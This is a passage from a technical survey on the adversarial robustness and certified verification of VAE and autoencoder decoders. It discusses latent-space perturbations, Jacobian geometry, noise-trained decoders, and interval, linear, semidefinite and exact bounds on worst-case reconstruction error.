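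Measuring perturbations in units of σ can also mislead, since σ depends on the training settings. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.01 puts more weight on accurate reconstruction, and the best σ for a column of length 10 falls from 0.1 to 0.01. A latent box of radius 0.5σ then allows output changes of only 0.05 along that coordinate, so the model looks ten times as robust although the decoder is unchanged. Raising the weight β on the KL term has the opposite effect, because β multiplies γ in the formula. Two models with the same certified error at the same α may therefore have guarantees over regions of very different size.

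### Random noise and the worst corner

Training controls the average effect of the noise, and in many dimensions the worst case can be far larger. Take 16 latent dimensions, and let cᵢ = σᵢwᵢ be the output change when coordinate i moves by one standard deviation. Suppose that each cᵢ has length 1. If Gaussian noise has α times the usual standard deviation, the expected squared change in the output is

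α²(‖c₁‖² + … + ‖c₁₆‖²) = 16α²,

whatever the angles between these vectors.

At a corner of the latent box, every coordinate moves up or down by α standard deviations, so the output changes by α(±c₁ ± … ± c₁₆). If the vectors c₁, …, c₁₆ are parallel, all 16 effects add up at the corner with the right signs, and the squared change there is (16α)² = 256α². If they are orthogonal, the squared change is 16α² at every corner, by Pythagoras' theorem. For α = 0.5, the largest squared change at a corner is 64 in the parallel case and 4 in the orthogonal case, while the average under Gaussian noise is 4 in both.

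Sampling rarely reveals the difference. In the parallel case, only 2 of the 65,536 corners reach the maximum, and Gaussian noise produces a change that large about once in 16,000 draws. A gradient attack finds the right signs immediately because, in a linear decoder, they are the signs of the gradient.

Even slight alignment has a large effect. If every pair of vectors has a cosine of 0.1 (an angle of about 84 degrees), the worst corner gives (16 + 240 × 0.1)α² = 40α², which is 2.5 times the average. With 128 dimensions and the same cosine, the worst corner is nearly 14 times the average.

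Some definitions of robustness, like the training objective, can miss large changes in the output. Camuto and colleagues call a VAE r-robust to a perturbation if the perturbed reconstruction is more likely than not to stay within distance r of the clean one. A VAE can meet this definition even if nearly half of the sampled codes produce reconstructions that exceed that distance by any amount.

### Why VAEs tend towards orthogonal columns

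Parallel columns are also inefficient for the VAE. If 16 coordinates produce the same change in the picture, one could produce it alone and the other 15 could return to the prior, which would reduce the KL term. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) works out this tendency in general and compares the outcome to principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data by orthogonal directions of greatest variation.

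Their explanation starts from the encoder's restriction to independent noise in each coordinate, which makes the training objective depend on the choice of latent axes. If the encoder could also choose how the noise in different coordinates is correlated, rotating the latent space would leave the objective unchanged.

An example from the paper uses a decoder that maps the code (x, y) to (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y). The squared lengths of its columns are 50 and 3, so noise with standard deviations σₓ and σᵧ causes an average squared change in the output of 50σₓ² + 3σᵧ². If the product σₓσᵧ is fixed, which keeps the KL term roughly constant, the lowest possible average is 2√(50 × 3) ≈ 24.5 times that product. The encoder reaches this minimum by adding less noise to x than to y. If the encoder rotates the codes by 45 degrees and the decoder undoes the rotation, noise-free reconstructions stay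 the same, but the squared column lengths become 30.5 and 22.5 and the lowest average rises to 52.4 times the product.

The minimum depends on the product of the column lengths. This product is at least the volume of the parallelepiped that the columns span, and equals it only when the columns are orthogonal. Rotating the latent space doesn't change that volume, so the best rotation is the one that makes the columns orthogonal. In the example, it would lower the average to about 23.2σₓσᵧ.

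Rolínek and colleagues proved a version of this for nonlinear decoders by linearising the decoder at the posterior mean of every input. They fixed the total KL loss and minimised the effect of the noise over all choices of σ and all rotations. Every local minimum of this problem is global, and at each minimum the columns of every Jacobian are orthogonal. The proof assumes that each latent coordinate is either precise, with σ far below 1, or unused, with σ near 1 and no influence on the output. In their experiments, a KL formula simplified using this assumption stayed within 3 per cent of the true value for over 90 per cent of the training time.

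They then measured how far trained decoders were from orthogonality. A score of 0 means the columns are exactly orthogonal, and an untrained random decoder serves as the baseline. The dSprites dataset contains simple drawn shapes.

| Model | dSprites | MNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1.08 | 1.59 | 1.36 |
| Autoencoder without noise | 1.62 | 1.83 | 1.87 |
| β-VAE with correlated noise | 1.73 | 1.93 | 2.02 |
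| Random decoder | 1.86 | 2.11 | 2.11 |

Of these four models, the ordinary VAE had the lowest score on each dataset, and a standard β-VAE scored even lower on dSprites (0.76). The tendency toward orthogonality nearly disappeared when the encoder could correlate its noise, as the theory predicts. But on MNIST, the VAE's decoder was still closer to the random baseline than to orthogonality. A β-VAE scored 0.00 on artificial data with two linear factors, but 0.18 when the factors acted nonlinearly. The scores cannot be converted into worst-case errors, partly because the measure is unstable when two singular values are almost equal.

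Orthogonal columns protect against only some attacks. They remove the gap between the average and the worst corner of a latent box, but rotating the latent space does not change the singular values of J. The rotation therefore neither helps nor hinders an attacker who can move the code by a fixed Euclidean distance, as in Lu and Chen's tests. The theorem also applies only at the posterior mean, and the columns may line up again elsewhere in the box.

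### Codes that training never reached

During training, the decoder receives a cloud of codes for each image, centred at μ with spread σ. The mixture of these clouds over all images is called the aggregate posterior, and nothing in the objective controls the decoder's output outside it. Suppose a model with a one-dimensional latent space has only two training images, whose codes have means of −1 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.1. The code 0 is the most likely one under the prior, but it lies ten standard deviations from both means, so the decoder practically never receives it during training.

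*Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry* (Khan and Storkey, 2022) traces such gaps to competing terms in the objective. The objective can be split into the reconstruction error, the entropy of each posterior, and the mismatch between the aggregate posterior and the prior. Accurate reconstruction favours narrow posteriors, while high entropy favours wide ones. The resulting posteriors need not combine to match the smooth Gaussian prior. Lu and Chen add a lack of training data as another cause.

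A large latent box can include codes the decoder was not trained on, even when the box seems to describe ordinary noise. With ten latent dimensions, sampled codes typically lie about √10, or 3.2, standard deviations from the mean. A box wide enough to hold 97 per cent of them (α = 3) has corners 3√10, or 9.5, standard deviations away, and fewer than one sample in a hundred trillion falls that far out. Unless the codes sampled for another image cover a corner, the decoder was not trained there, but a certificate for the box must still hold there.

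Khan and Storkey did not attack the code directly. Their method resembles the untargeted input attack of Kuzina and colleagues, which looks for the small image change η that moves the mean code furthest, but it also counts the movement of the standard deviations. If J_μ and J_σ are the encoder's matrices of derivatives for the mean and the standard deviations, the squared movement of the code, averaged over the sampling noise, is about ηᵀGη, with

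G = J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ.

For an image perturbation η of a given length, the code changes most when η points along the eigenvector of G with the largest eigenvalue. Khan and Storkey call G a pullback metric because it measures the distance between two images by the distance between their codes. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, the encoder has a directional bias that an attacker can exploit in a single step.

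A single step along this eigenvector visibly changed the reconstructions of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CelebA images but barely changed the input images. Khan and Storkey then trained models on MNIST and FashionMNIST with 50 values of β between 0.01 and 10. As β rose, the largest eigenvalue fell, and it took a larger step along any of the five leading eigenvectors to raise the reconstruction error noticeably. Part of this gain in robustness may be an artefact of their attack formula, which multiplies the step size by the eigenvalue. The same nominal step therefore changes the image more when the encoder is steeper, as it is at low β.

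They also report that the entropy of the eigenvalues fell as β increased, and take this to mean that the encoder's sensitivity became more even across directions. This interpretation is doubtful. The usual entropy, computed after scaling the eigenvalues to sum to 1, is highest when they are all equal, so a fall would suggest less even sensitivity. Without that scaling, the entropy also depends on the overall size of the eigenvalues.

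Increasing β did not stop the attacks of Kuzina and colleagues, who changed FashionMNIST images by perturbations of length up to 1. They made 500 targeted attacks by pairing each of 50 originals with 10 targets. They also made 300 untargeted attacks, six per original, because the result depended on where the search started. Between β = 1 and β = 10, the average KL term fell from 15.1 to 3.9, so the posteriors were much closer to the prior. Since this gave no protection, mismatch with the prior is somewhat less likely to be the main cause. However, the KL term measures each posterior separately, not how well the posteriors together fill the latent space.

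Gaps in the latent space cannot explain every successful attack, because a targeted attack that succeeds ends at the code of a real image, where the decoder is well trained and works as intended. In a two-dimensional example, Kuzina and colleagues steered a single image to the codes of several different targets in widely separated parts of the latent space.

The evidence that other attacks end in gaps is mostly indirect. Kuzina and colleagues used a likelihood-based score to measure how unusual images were under NVAE, a large hierarchical model. The altered faces always scored as more unusual than the real ones, but the score reflects the altered pixels as well as the position of the code. Khan and Storkey also cite a 2022 paper in which Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak found that attacks push codes towards regions of low or zero density. The defence in that paper uses a random sampling procedure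 to move the code before decoding.

Khan and Storkey tried to fill the gaps during training with a method called mixup. It takes two images, s₁ and s₂, and their codes, z₁ and z₂, and blends both pairs with the same random weight t:

s* = t s₁ + (1 − t) s₂ and z* = t z₁ + (1 − t) z₂.

An extra penalty, ‖z* − encoder(s*)‖ + ‖D(z*) − s*‖, trains the encoder to map the blended image s* to the blended code z*, and the decoder D to map z* back to s*. With this penalty, the largest eigenvalue of G fell on both MNIST and FashionMNIST, without the blurring that a high β causes.

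Mixup defines an output for the codes between two clouds, but that output is two images laid over each other, such as a faint 3 on top of a faint 7. The blends also stay mostly near the original codes, since under the distribution that Khan and Storkey chose for t, only a third fall in the middle half of the line between the two codes. They acknowledge that empty regions may remain. They measured robustness by changing the input, so their results do not show whether the decoder itself handles altered codes better.

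### Decoders trained on noisy codes

Developers of image generators face a similar problem even without an attacker. In latent diffusion, one network generates a code by removing noise step by step, and a decoder turns the code into a picture. The generated codes contain errors, so the decoder must handle codes that no encoder produced. Since 2025, some of these systems have used representation autoencoders, which combine a decoder with a frozen encoder pretrained to recognise images. This encoder outputs a single code for each image, with no σ, so the decoder receives noisy codes in training only if the developers add noise.

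*Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) added Gaussian noise to the codes while training the decoder. Results were measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a set of images with those of real photographs and is lower for better images. The noise improved the FID of generated images for every encoder tested, with the largest gains for the weaker ones. With the MAE-B encoder, the FID fell from 16.14 to 8.38. The noise also made the FID of ordinary reconstructions slightly worse, and more noise strengthened both effects.

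*Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) explains the benefit through the Jacobian. If the noise has standard deviation ν in every coordinate and the decoder is nearly linear over that distance, the expected error is

E‖s − D(z + νε)‖² ≈ ‖s − D(z)‖² + ν²(g₁² + g₂² + …).

Noise therefore adds a penalty on the sum of the squared singular values, which discourages steepness in all directions. The method also adds noise of a fixed size to each generated code before decoding it, so the decoder receives the kind of noisy code it was trained on. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* likewise treats noise as a way to prepare a text decoder for the generator's errors.

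This penalty does little to single out the worst direction, so good average performance under noise does not guarantee good performance in the worst case. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, a decoder with a singular value of 10 in one direction and zero in the others receives about the same penalty as a decoder with a value of 0.32 in every direction, but it is more than 30 times as steep in its worst direction.

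### Errors that follow particular directions

Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders*, studied which errors in a code do the most damage to the picture. For a random error δ in the code, they approximate the expected squared change in the pixels by

E‖D(z + δ) − D(z)‖² ≈ tr(JᵀJ C), where C = E[δδᵀ].

The matrix JᵀJ describes how sensitive the decoder is in each direction, and C describes how large the errors are in each direction. The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries of their product. Suppose the decoder multiplies squared errors by 100 in one direction and by 1 in another. If the code has a squared error of 0.01 in each direction, the pixel error is 1.01. If the squared error is instead 0.001 in the sensitive direction and 0.019 in the other, the total error in the code is the same, but the pixel error is 0.119.

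Training a VAE does something like this automatically. Its C contains the encoder's variances σᵢ², which training makes small where the decoder is highly sensitive to latent changes. Du and colleagues point out that freezing the encoder removes this adjustment, because the decoder's sensitivity can no longer affect the scale of the codes.

In their main experiments, Du and colleagues used DINOv3-L, a large vision network, and averaged the outputs of 23 of its layers to form the code. They compared decoders by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure on which a loss of 10 decibels means ten times the mean squared error. The standard decoder, trained with Gaussian noise, reached 27.0 decibels on the full average. Leaving out a single shallow layer lowered the score by up to 3 decibels, and averaging only seven of the layers lowered it to 12.5 decibels.

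To make the decoder less sensitive to such changes, they trained it on averages of randomly chosen layers, a method they call FuseReg. In a shorter experiment, they compared it with Gaussian noise and two kinds of dropout, one that blanks out whole image patches and one that blanks out individual channels of the code. They adjusted all of these to move the codes by the same mean squared distance. The PSNRs, in decibels, were as follows.

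| Training perturbation | All 23 layers | Seven layers | One layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 24.1 | 13.2 | 18.2 |
| Patch dropout | 16.8 | 13.0 | 15.5 |
| Channel dropout | 14.0 | 13.8 | 14.2 |
| FuseReg | 26.1 | 23.1 | 24.1 |

On the seven-layer codes, the decoder trained on Gaussian noise made about ten times the squared error of the FuseReg decoder. The geometry explains much of the difference. At each image patch, the differences between 23 layers span at most 22 directions in a 1,024-dimensional space. Gaussian noise spreads evenly over the whole space, so only about 2 per cent of its energy falls in those directions, whereas all the energy of FuseReg's perturbations does. The comparison favours FuseReg, because the tests used the same kind of change as its training. Still, it clearly shows that a decoder can train on plenty of noise and fail under a structured change.

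FuseReg also improved generated images. When Du and colleagues decoded the same 50,000 codes from one generator with both decoders, FuseReg lowered the FID from 3.01 to 2.21. The advantage disappeared with guidance, a technique that steers the generator towards more typical images, and both decoders scored 1.25. Their explanation is that guidance keeps the codes close to real ones and that the remaining errors lie mostly outside the 22 directions, where FuseReg had not changed the decoder.

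Their second method, FuseLift, therefore aims to change the errors instead of the decoder. It trains the generator to produce the output of the decoder's first linear layer rather than the original code. That layer stretches the directions to which the decoder is sensitive, so training penalises errors in those directions more heavily. The FID under guidance fell from 1.25 to 1.07, with the decoder and all reconstructions unchanged.

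Both methods reduce the average damage from one generator's errors, but Du and colleagues did not test either against an attacker who chooses the change to the code. For future work, they suggest penalising the decoder's Jacobian directly to make the decoder less sensitive in directions that layer disagreements do not cover.

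## The first bounds on a decoder's output: intervals, linear relaxations and exact solvers, 2018 to 2020

The first methods for bounding a decoder's output over a whole latent box came from work on image classifiers, where the question is whether a small change to the input can change the label. These methods carry over to decoders fairly easily because a decoder is also a stack of layers with a bounded input. The main new difficulty is the squared reconstruction error, which depends on all the pixels together.

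### Passing intervals through the layers

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes lower and upper bounds on every neuron's value, one layer at a time. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes each interval by its centre m and radius r. For a latent box, the calculation starts with m = μ and r = ασ.

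A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a vector b and applies an activation function. The first two operations, which together form an affine map, change the centre and radius to

m′ = Wm + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Suppose a neuron computes 2z₁ − 3z₂ + 0.5, where z₁ lies within 0.1 of 0.5 and z₂ lies within 0.2 of 0.1. The new centre is 1.2 and the new radius is 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.8, so the result lies between 0.4 and 2. The radius needs absolute values because the largest result comes from raising z₁ and lowering z₂, and both changes push in the same direction.

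The activation function is often ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. It never falls as x rises, so IBP applies it to both limits, and an interval from −1 to 3 becomes one from 0 to 3. The same rule works for other increasing functions, such as the sigmoid. According to Gowal and colleagues, the whole calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

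At the last layer, IBP has a lower limit lb and an upper limit ub for every pixel. A pixel is furthest from its original value s at one end of its interval, so Dathathri and colleagues take the larger of the two distances for each pixel, square it and add up the results:

U = Σᵢ max(|ubᵢ − sᵢ|, |sᵢ − lbᵢ|)².

If a pixel was 0.3 in the original and its interval runs from 0.2 to 0.7, it contributes 0.4² = 0.16 to the bound. The bound is sound because every code in the box decodes to pixel values within their intervals.

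### Two ways to lose accuracy

A decoder with a single latent coordinate shows where the bound becomes loose. Let z lie between −1 and 1, let

h₁ = ReLU(z) and h₂ = ReLU(−z),

and let the output be the two-pixel image (h₁, h₂). The original image is (0, 0). When z is positive h₂ is zero, and when z is negative h₁ is zero, so the squared error is always z² and its true maximum is 1. IBP finds that each pixel lies between 0 and 1, and the formula gives 1 + 1 = 2.

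Both intervals are exact here, since h₁ reaches 1 at z = 1 and h₂ reaches 1 at z = −1. The bound is too high because no single code produces both extremes, so better limits on individual pixels would not lower it.

With one more layer, the decoder outputs a single pixel, h₁ + h₂, whose original value is 0. This sum equals |z| and never exceeds 1, but IBP adds two intervals from 0 to 1 and gets one from 0 to 2. This time the interval itself is too wide, because IBP does not account for h₁ and h₂ depending on the same z.

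| Output | True worst squared error | Bound from IBP | Bound from exact pixel ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| (h₁, h₂) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| h₁ + h₂ | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Interval bounds ignore dependencies between neurons, and the resulting error can grow with depth. Jordan and Dimakis (2021), in *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models*, note that the box with radius |W|r is the tightest one that contains the result of an affine map, so the error comes from using a box at all. For example, if a layer rotates a two-dimensional square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around the result is √2 times as wide as the original square. After eight such layers, the square is back where it started, but the interval bounds are 16 times too wide. Zonotopes, which are affine images of boxes, avoid this particular error because they can rotate with the square.

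If the pixel ranges are exact, the loss from bounding each pixel alone is at most a factor of n for an image of n pixels, because no pixel can contribute more than the true worst-case error p*. For a 28-by-28 image, that factor can be as large as 784. With both losses combined, Dathathri and colleagues could use intervals to certify half of the images on an MNIST decoder only up to an α of about 0.01.

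### Triangles and straight lines

A linear program maximises a linear expression subject to linear constraints, and solvers handle large ones efficiently. A ReLU is not linear, but Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, enclosed it in a triangle. If a neuron's input x lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then its output y satisfies

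y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The first two constraints bound the ReLU from below, and the third bounds it from above with the straight line joining its values at l and u. Interval arithmetic gives l and u. A neuron whose interval does not cross zero needs no relaxation, since its output is either always 0 or always equal to its input.

In the toy decoder, the upper lines are h₁ ≤ (1 + z)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − z)/2. Because z remains a variable in the linear program, it cancels when the two inequalities are added. This gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1, so the program recovers the exact range of the one-pixel output.

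To bound a real decoder's output, a user would solve two linear programs for each pixel, one for its largest value and one for its smallest. Ehlers also proposed doing this for every neuron, using the tighter limits to draw smaller triangles, and repeating the process. A decoder with 10,000 neurons would need 20,000 linear programs per round.

CROWN, a method from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, replaces the linear program with a formula. It gives each neuron one upper line and one lower line, then works backwards from the output. To find an upper limit for a pixel, it substitutes the upper line for each neuron with a positive weight and the lower line for each neuron with a negative weight. After repeating this through all the layers, it has a linear function of the code, a·z + c, that is never below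 the pixel's value. The maximum of this function over the latent box is

a·μ + c + α Σⱼ |aⱼ| σⱼ.

For h₁ + h₂, the substitution gives (1 + z)/2 + (1 − z)/2 = 1. CROWN uses only one lower line where the triangle has two, so its bounds can be looser than the linear program's, but it is much faster. Zhang and colleagues report a certificate for a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. CROWN also handles curved activation functions, such as the sigmoid and tanh.

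More computing power does not necessarily make these relaxations much tighter. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that methods of this kind share a limit, which for ReLU networks is the full linear program with triangles. They spent more than 22 processor-years computing this limit for classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For each image, they looked for the largest perturbation size at which they could guarantee the label. The smallest perturbation that an attack needed to change the label was consistently 1.5 to 5 times as large. The full linear program narrowed this gap only slightly compared with an earlier method that needed less computation.

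A weak attack could account for part of such a gap, but a substantial gap remained when Salman and colleagues compared the relaxation with exact answers, where they had them. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) later overcame this limit with tighter inequalities for individual neurons.

### Why the squared error does not fit a linear program

The triangle relaxation links the pixels, but bounding each pixel separately loses that link. For the two-pixel toy decoder, the linear program again gives each pixel a range of 0 to 1, so the error bound is still 2. The relaxed constraints also imply h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1, so maximizing h₁² + h₂² over both pixels together gives a bound of 1, which is exact.

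That value is hard to find. A linear programming solver accepts only a linear objective, and a sum of squares can have many separate peaks, just as a linear decoder's error can peak at many corners of the latent box. In the toy problem, the peaks are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the error halfway between them is only 0.5.

Dathathri and colleagues point out that linear and mixed-integer solvers need a further relaxation that makes the objective linear. One option is to replace each square by a straight line above it. If a pixel's error e lies between a and b, then

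e² ≤ (a + b)e − ab.

In the toy decoder this gives h₁² ≤ h₁ and h₂² ≤ h₂, so the total error is at most h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1, and the gap disappears.

This works less well on a decoder that reconstructs the image accurately at the mean code. If each pixel can then move about equally far up or down, a is close to −b, and the line is nearly flat at about b². The linear program then loses almost all information about which pixels can move together. For example, suppose z₁ and z₂ lie between −1 and 1, and a linear decoder outputs (z₁ + z₂)/2 and (z₁ − z₂)/2. If the original image is (0, 0), the true squared error is (z₁² + z₂²)/2, which is at most 1, but both lines are flat and the bound is 2. This decoder has no ReLU, so the entire loss comes from bounding each pixel's squared error with a line.

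Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, developed a more general approach for properties that combine several outputs. One of their examples concerns a network that predicts the motion of a damped pendulum, whose energy should never increase. Energy involves the square of the speed, so the property is quadratic, like reconstruction error. They collect the network's inputs and outputs in a vector v, together with the number 1, and write the property as

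vᵀQv = tr(QX), where X = vvᵀ.

The matrix Q contains fixed coefficients, and X contains the product of every pair of entries in v. The expression is linear in X, so the remaining task is to limit which products the relaxation allows. In 2020, Dathathri and colleagues applied a semidefinite relaxation to a VAE decoder, using the same principle for all the network's neurons.

### Exact solvers

A ReLU network is linear for any fixed pattern of which neurons are on (positive input) and which are off. The toy decoder has two on/off patterns, giving the output (z, 0) for positive z and (0, −z) for negative z. An exact method either solves each pattern or proves that it can't affect the result. With k neurons that could be on or off, there are up to 2ᵏ patterns.

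Ehlers combined linear programming with a satisfiability (SAT) solver, which searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The SAT solver chooses which neurons are on, and the linear program checks whether any input is compatible with the choices so far. If none is, the solver discards every case that contains those choices. Mixed-integer programming instead represents each choice by a variable that must be 0 or 1.

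Exact methods can find failures that attacks miss. Gowal and colleagues show an example with a handwritten 8. A gradient attack with 200 steps and 10 random restarts found no permitted change that altered the classifier's answer, but an exhaustive search found one that made the network classify the image as a 2.

The time exact solvers need grows quickly with the size of the network. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), the first formal verification method for neural networks was tested on a network with three hidden neurons, and exact methods in general still needed several hours for networks with hundreds or thousands of neurons. Zhang and colleagues cite a verification time of several hours for one example on a network with 300 neurons and only five inputs. Salman and colleagues note that the time also depends on training, since mixed-integer solvers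 are fast on networks trained to be easy to verify and much slower on ordinary ones.

### An exact bound for a small autoencoder

*Quality Guarantees for Autoencoders via Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks* (Böing, Roy and colleagues, 2020) gave the first exact bounds on an autoencoder's worst-case error. They studied ordinary autoencoders without sampling noise. For an autoencoder f and a region A of inputs, rather than a latent box, they sought the largest distance between any input x in A and its reconstruction f(x).

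Their method expresses a question about error as a logical formula that describes every neuron, requires x to lie in A, and requires the error to exceed a chosen value ε. They gave the formula to Z3, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which extends SAT solving to formulas about real numbers. Any solution Z3 finds is an input with an error above ε. If Z3 proves that no solution exists, ε is a certified upper bound on the error. The method doubles or halves ε until it has one value that the error can exceed and one that it cannot, then repeatedly tests the midpoint between them until the worst-case error is known to the desired accuracy.

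Squared error was difficult to use here as well because it is nonlinear. Böing and colleagues measured error by the largest difference at any single point (the ℓ∞ norm), and their method also allows the sum of absolute differences. Both measures can be expressed in linear formulas. The team considered other norms possible in principle but judged that solving nonlinear formulas would take too much computation.

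Their two networks each had 35 inputs, 5 hidden ReLU neurons and 35 linear outputs. One was trained on noisy sine curves and the other on ECG5000, a collection of heartbeat recordings, both cut into windows of 35 time points. The regions were narrow bands around typical curves, with a width of 0.2 for the sine curves and a margin of 0.25 for the heartbeats. For comparison, they drew random inputs from each region and recorded the largest error.

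| Data | Regions | Worst-case error from the solver | Largest error from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine curves | 4 | 0.266 to 0.422 | 0.189 to 0.255 |
| Heartbeats | 8 | 0.766 to 1.453 | 0.546 to 1.255 |

The solver's values are accurate to within 0.025. They exceeded the sampled values in all twelve regions, by 14 to 65 per cent. Böing and colleagues did not compare the solver with a gradient attack, which would probably have come closer to the solver's values than random sampling did.

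They also used the bounds to check whether reconstructions from two classes of heartbeat could overlap, but could rule out overlap only in the last of the four time windows.

An ℓ∞ guarantee bounds squared error only fairly loosely. For one of the sine regions, the solver returned 0.297, so the true worst difference at a single time point is at most 0.322. The result guarantees only that the region's largest squared error, summed over all 35 points, is between 0.07 and about 3.6 (35 × 0.322²).

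These networks were small even for an exact method, because five ReLU neurons have at most 32 on–off patterns. Finding the largest positive and negative error at every time point would take 70 linear programs per pattern, or at most 2,240 small problems per region. Böing and colleagues nevertheless compared running times on a scale extending to 4,500 seconds. They attribute the poor scaling to Z3, which is not specialised for neural networks, and say their approach could not handle MNIST.

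The same formula would work for a latent box if it described only the decoder, limited z to the box and kept the original image fixed. The obstacle is the decoder's size. The MNIST decoder that Dathathri and colleagues verified in the same year had about 10,000 activations. Little work on exact and near-exact methods for autoencoders followed. *Safety and Robustness Verification of Autoencoder-Based Regression Models using the NNV Tool* (2022) still described its work as the first formal verification of autoencoders, and left VAEs for future work.

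## The semidefinite certificate of 2020 and its successors

Interval and linear bounds don't capture which pixels can be far from the original at the same time, and exact solvers take too long on a decoder with thousands of neurons. In 2020, Dathathri and colleagues tried a semidefinite relaxation, which represents the product of every pair of neurons and therefore suits a squared error. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang had introduced this relaxation for ReLU classifiers in 2018, but standard solvers needed so much memory that it worked only on small networks. Dathathri and colleagues wrote a solver that needs far less memory and applied it to the decoder of an ordinary VAE that had not been trained with verification in mind.

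### A ReLU as four inequalities

Suppose that a neuron receives a and outputs y = max(a, 0), and that interval bounds have already placed y between l and u. Then

y ≥ 0, y ≥ a, y(y − a) ≤ 0 and (y − l)(y − u) ≤ 0.

The first three inequalities describe the ReLU exactly. Because y and y − a are both non-negative, the third inequality holds only if their product is zero, so y equals 0 or a. The fourth is redundant in this exact description, but it helps once the solver relaxes the problem. An inequality of the same form describes the latent box, with the ends of each coordinate's range as l and u.

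The squared reconstruction error is also quadratic, so it enters the problem unchanged.

These inequalities close the gap in the two-pixel toy decoder, where z lies between −1 and 1, the outputs are h₁ = ReLU(z) and h₂ = ReLU(−z), and the original image is (0, 0). The true worst squared error is 1, and interval bounds give 2. For h₁, the third inequality is h₁² ≤ h₁z. The fourth, with limits of 0 and 1, is h₁² ≤ h₁. Averaging them gives

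h₁² ≤ h₁(1 + z)/2.

Since h₁ is not negative, it is at most (1 + z)/2, and so h₁² ≤ ((1 + z)/2)². The same argument gives h₂² ≤ ((1 − z)/2)². Adding the two results,

h₁² + h₂² ≤ ((1 + z)/2)² + ((1 − z)/2)² = (1 + z²)/2 ≤ 1.

The last step uses z² ≤ 1, which comes from the range of z. The bound is now exact.

### Turning the inequalities into a bound

For a real decoder, a solver has to find a useful combination of thousands of inequalities. It rearranges each inequality into a quantity that is never negative, such as h₁z − h₁², multiplies this by a non-negative weight called a multiplier, and adds the product to the error. The result is the Lagrangian, L(x, λ), where x lists all the activations in the network (including the latent code) and λ lists the multipliers.

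For activations that the decoder can produce, every term added to the error is zero or positive, so L is at least as large as the error. The maximum of L over all x within the interval limits is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case error p*, even though no code produces most of those x. Any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, and better ones make it tighter.

For the toy decoder, give a weight of 1 to each of the four quadratic inequalities for h₁ and h₂, and a weight of ½ to z² ≤ 1. The Lagrangian is then

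h₁² + h₂² + (h₁z − h₁²) + (h₁ − h₁²) + (−h₂z − h₂²) + (h₂ − h₂²) + ½(1 − z²),

which simplifies to

1 − (h₁ − (1 + z)/2)² − (h₂ − (1 − z)/2)².

Subtracting two squares from 1 gives at most 1 for all values of z, h₁ and h₂. If all the multipliers are zero, the Lagrangian is the error h₁² + h₂², whose maximum over the interval limits is 2, the same as the interval bound.

### From the Lagrangian to an eigenvalue

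Maximising the Lagrangian over the interval limits is still hard in general, because a quadratic function can have separate peaks at many corners. Dathathri and colleagues instead bound this maximum with an eigenvalue.

They first rescale every activation so that its limits are −1 and 1. The Lagrangian is then a constant, a linear part and a quadratic part, c + gᵀx + ½xᵀHx, whose coefficients depend on λ. With a 1 placed in front of x to make a longer vector v = (1, x), this becomes

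L = c + ½vᵀMv, where M has first row (0, gᵀ), first column (0, g), and H in the remaining block.

Next comes another list of non-negative weights, κ, with one weight for each entry of v. No entry of v has a square above 1, so

½vᵀMv ≤ ½Σκᵢ − ½vᵀ(diag(κ) − M)v.

Let m be the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix diag(κ) − M. If m is zero or positive, the last term can only lower the total, and the solver can drop it. If m is negative, the term can raise the total by at most ½(n + 1)|m|, where n is the number of activations. This gives the certificate

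U = c + ½Σκᵢ + ½(n + 1) max(0, −m).

The derivation holds for every non-negative λ and κ, so a solver can stop at any time and still have a valid bound, whereas an attack that stops early has only a weaker example. The usual form of the problem requires diag(κ) − M to have no negative eigenvalues, and restoring that condition after each step takes a lot of computation. The last term of U compensates for any violation, so λ and κ only need to be non-negative.

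The toy decoder has three activations (z, h₁ and h₂), and three choices of weights give these bounds:

| Multipliers λ | Weights κ | Bound U |
|---|---|---|
| All zero | All zero | 2.5 |
| All zero | Best choice | 2 |
| As in the worked example | All zero | 1 |

All three bounds are sound, and the last is exact.

### Improving the bound without storing the matrix

The solver lowers U by adjusting the weights λ and κ in small steps. At each step it finds the eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue, holds it fixed and differentiates U with respect to the weights. It then moves the weights against the gradient and resets any negative weight to zero. Dathathri and colleagues needed optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight. On one classifier, some weights had gradients of about 1,000 but final values of only about 0.01.

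Finding the eigenvector is the demanding part. For a decoder with 10,000 activations, the matrix has about 100 million entries. The Lanczos algorithm approximates the eigenvector using only products of the matrix with vectors, so it never needs the matrix itself. The software that trains neural networks can compute such products by automatic differentiation, because

Hv = the gradient with respect to x of v · ∇L(x),

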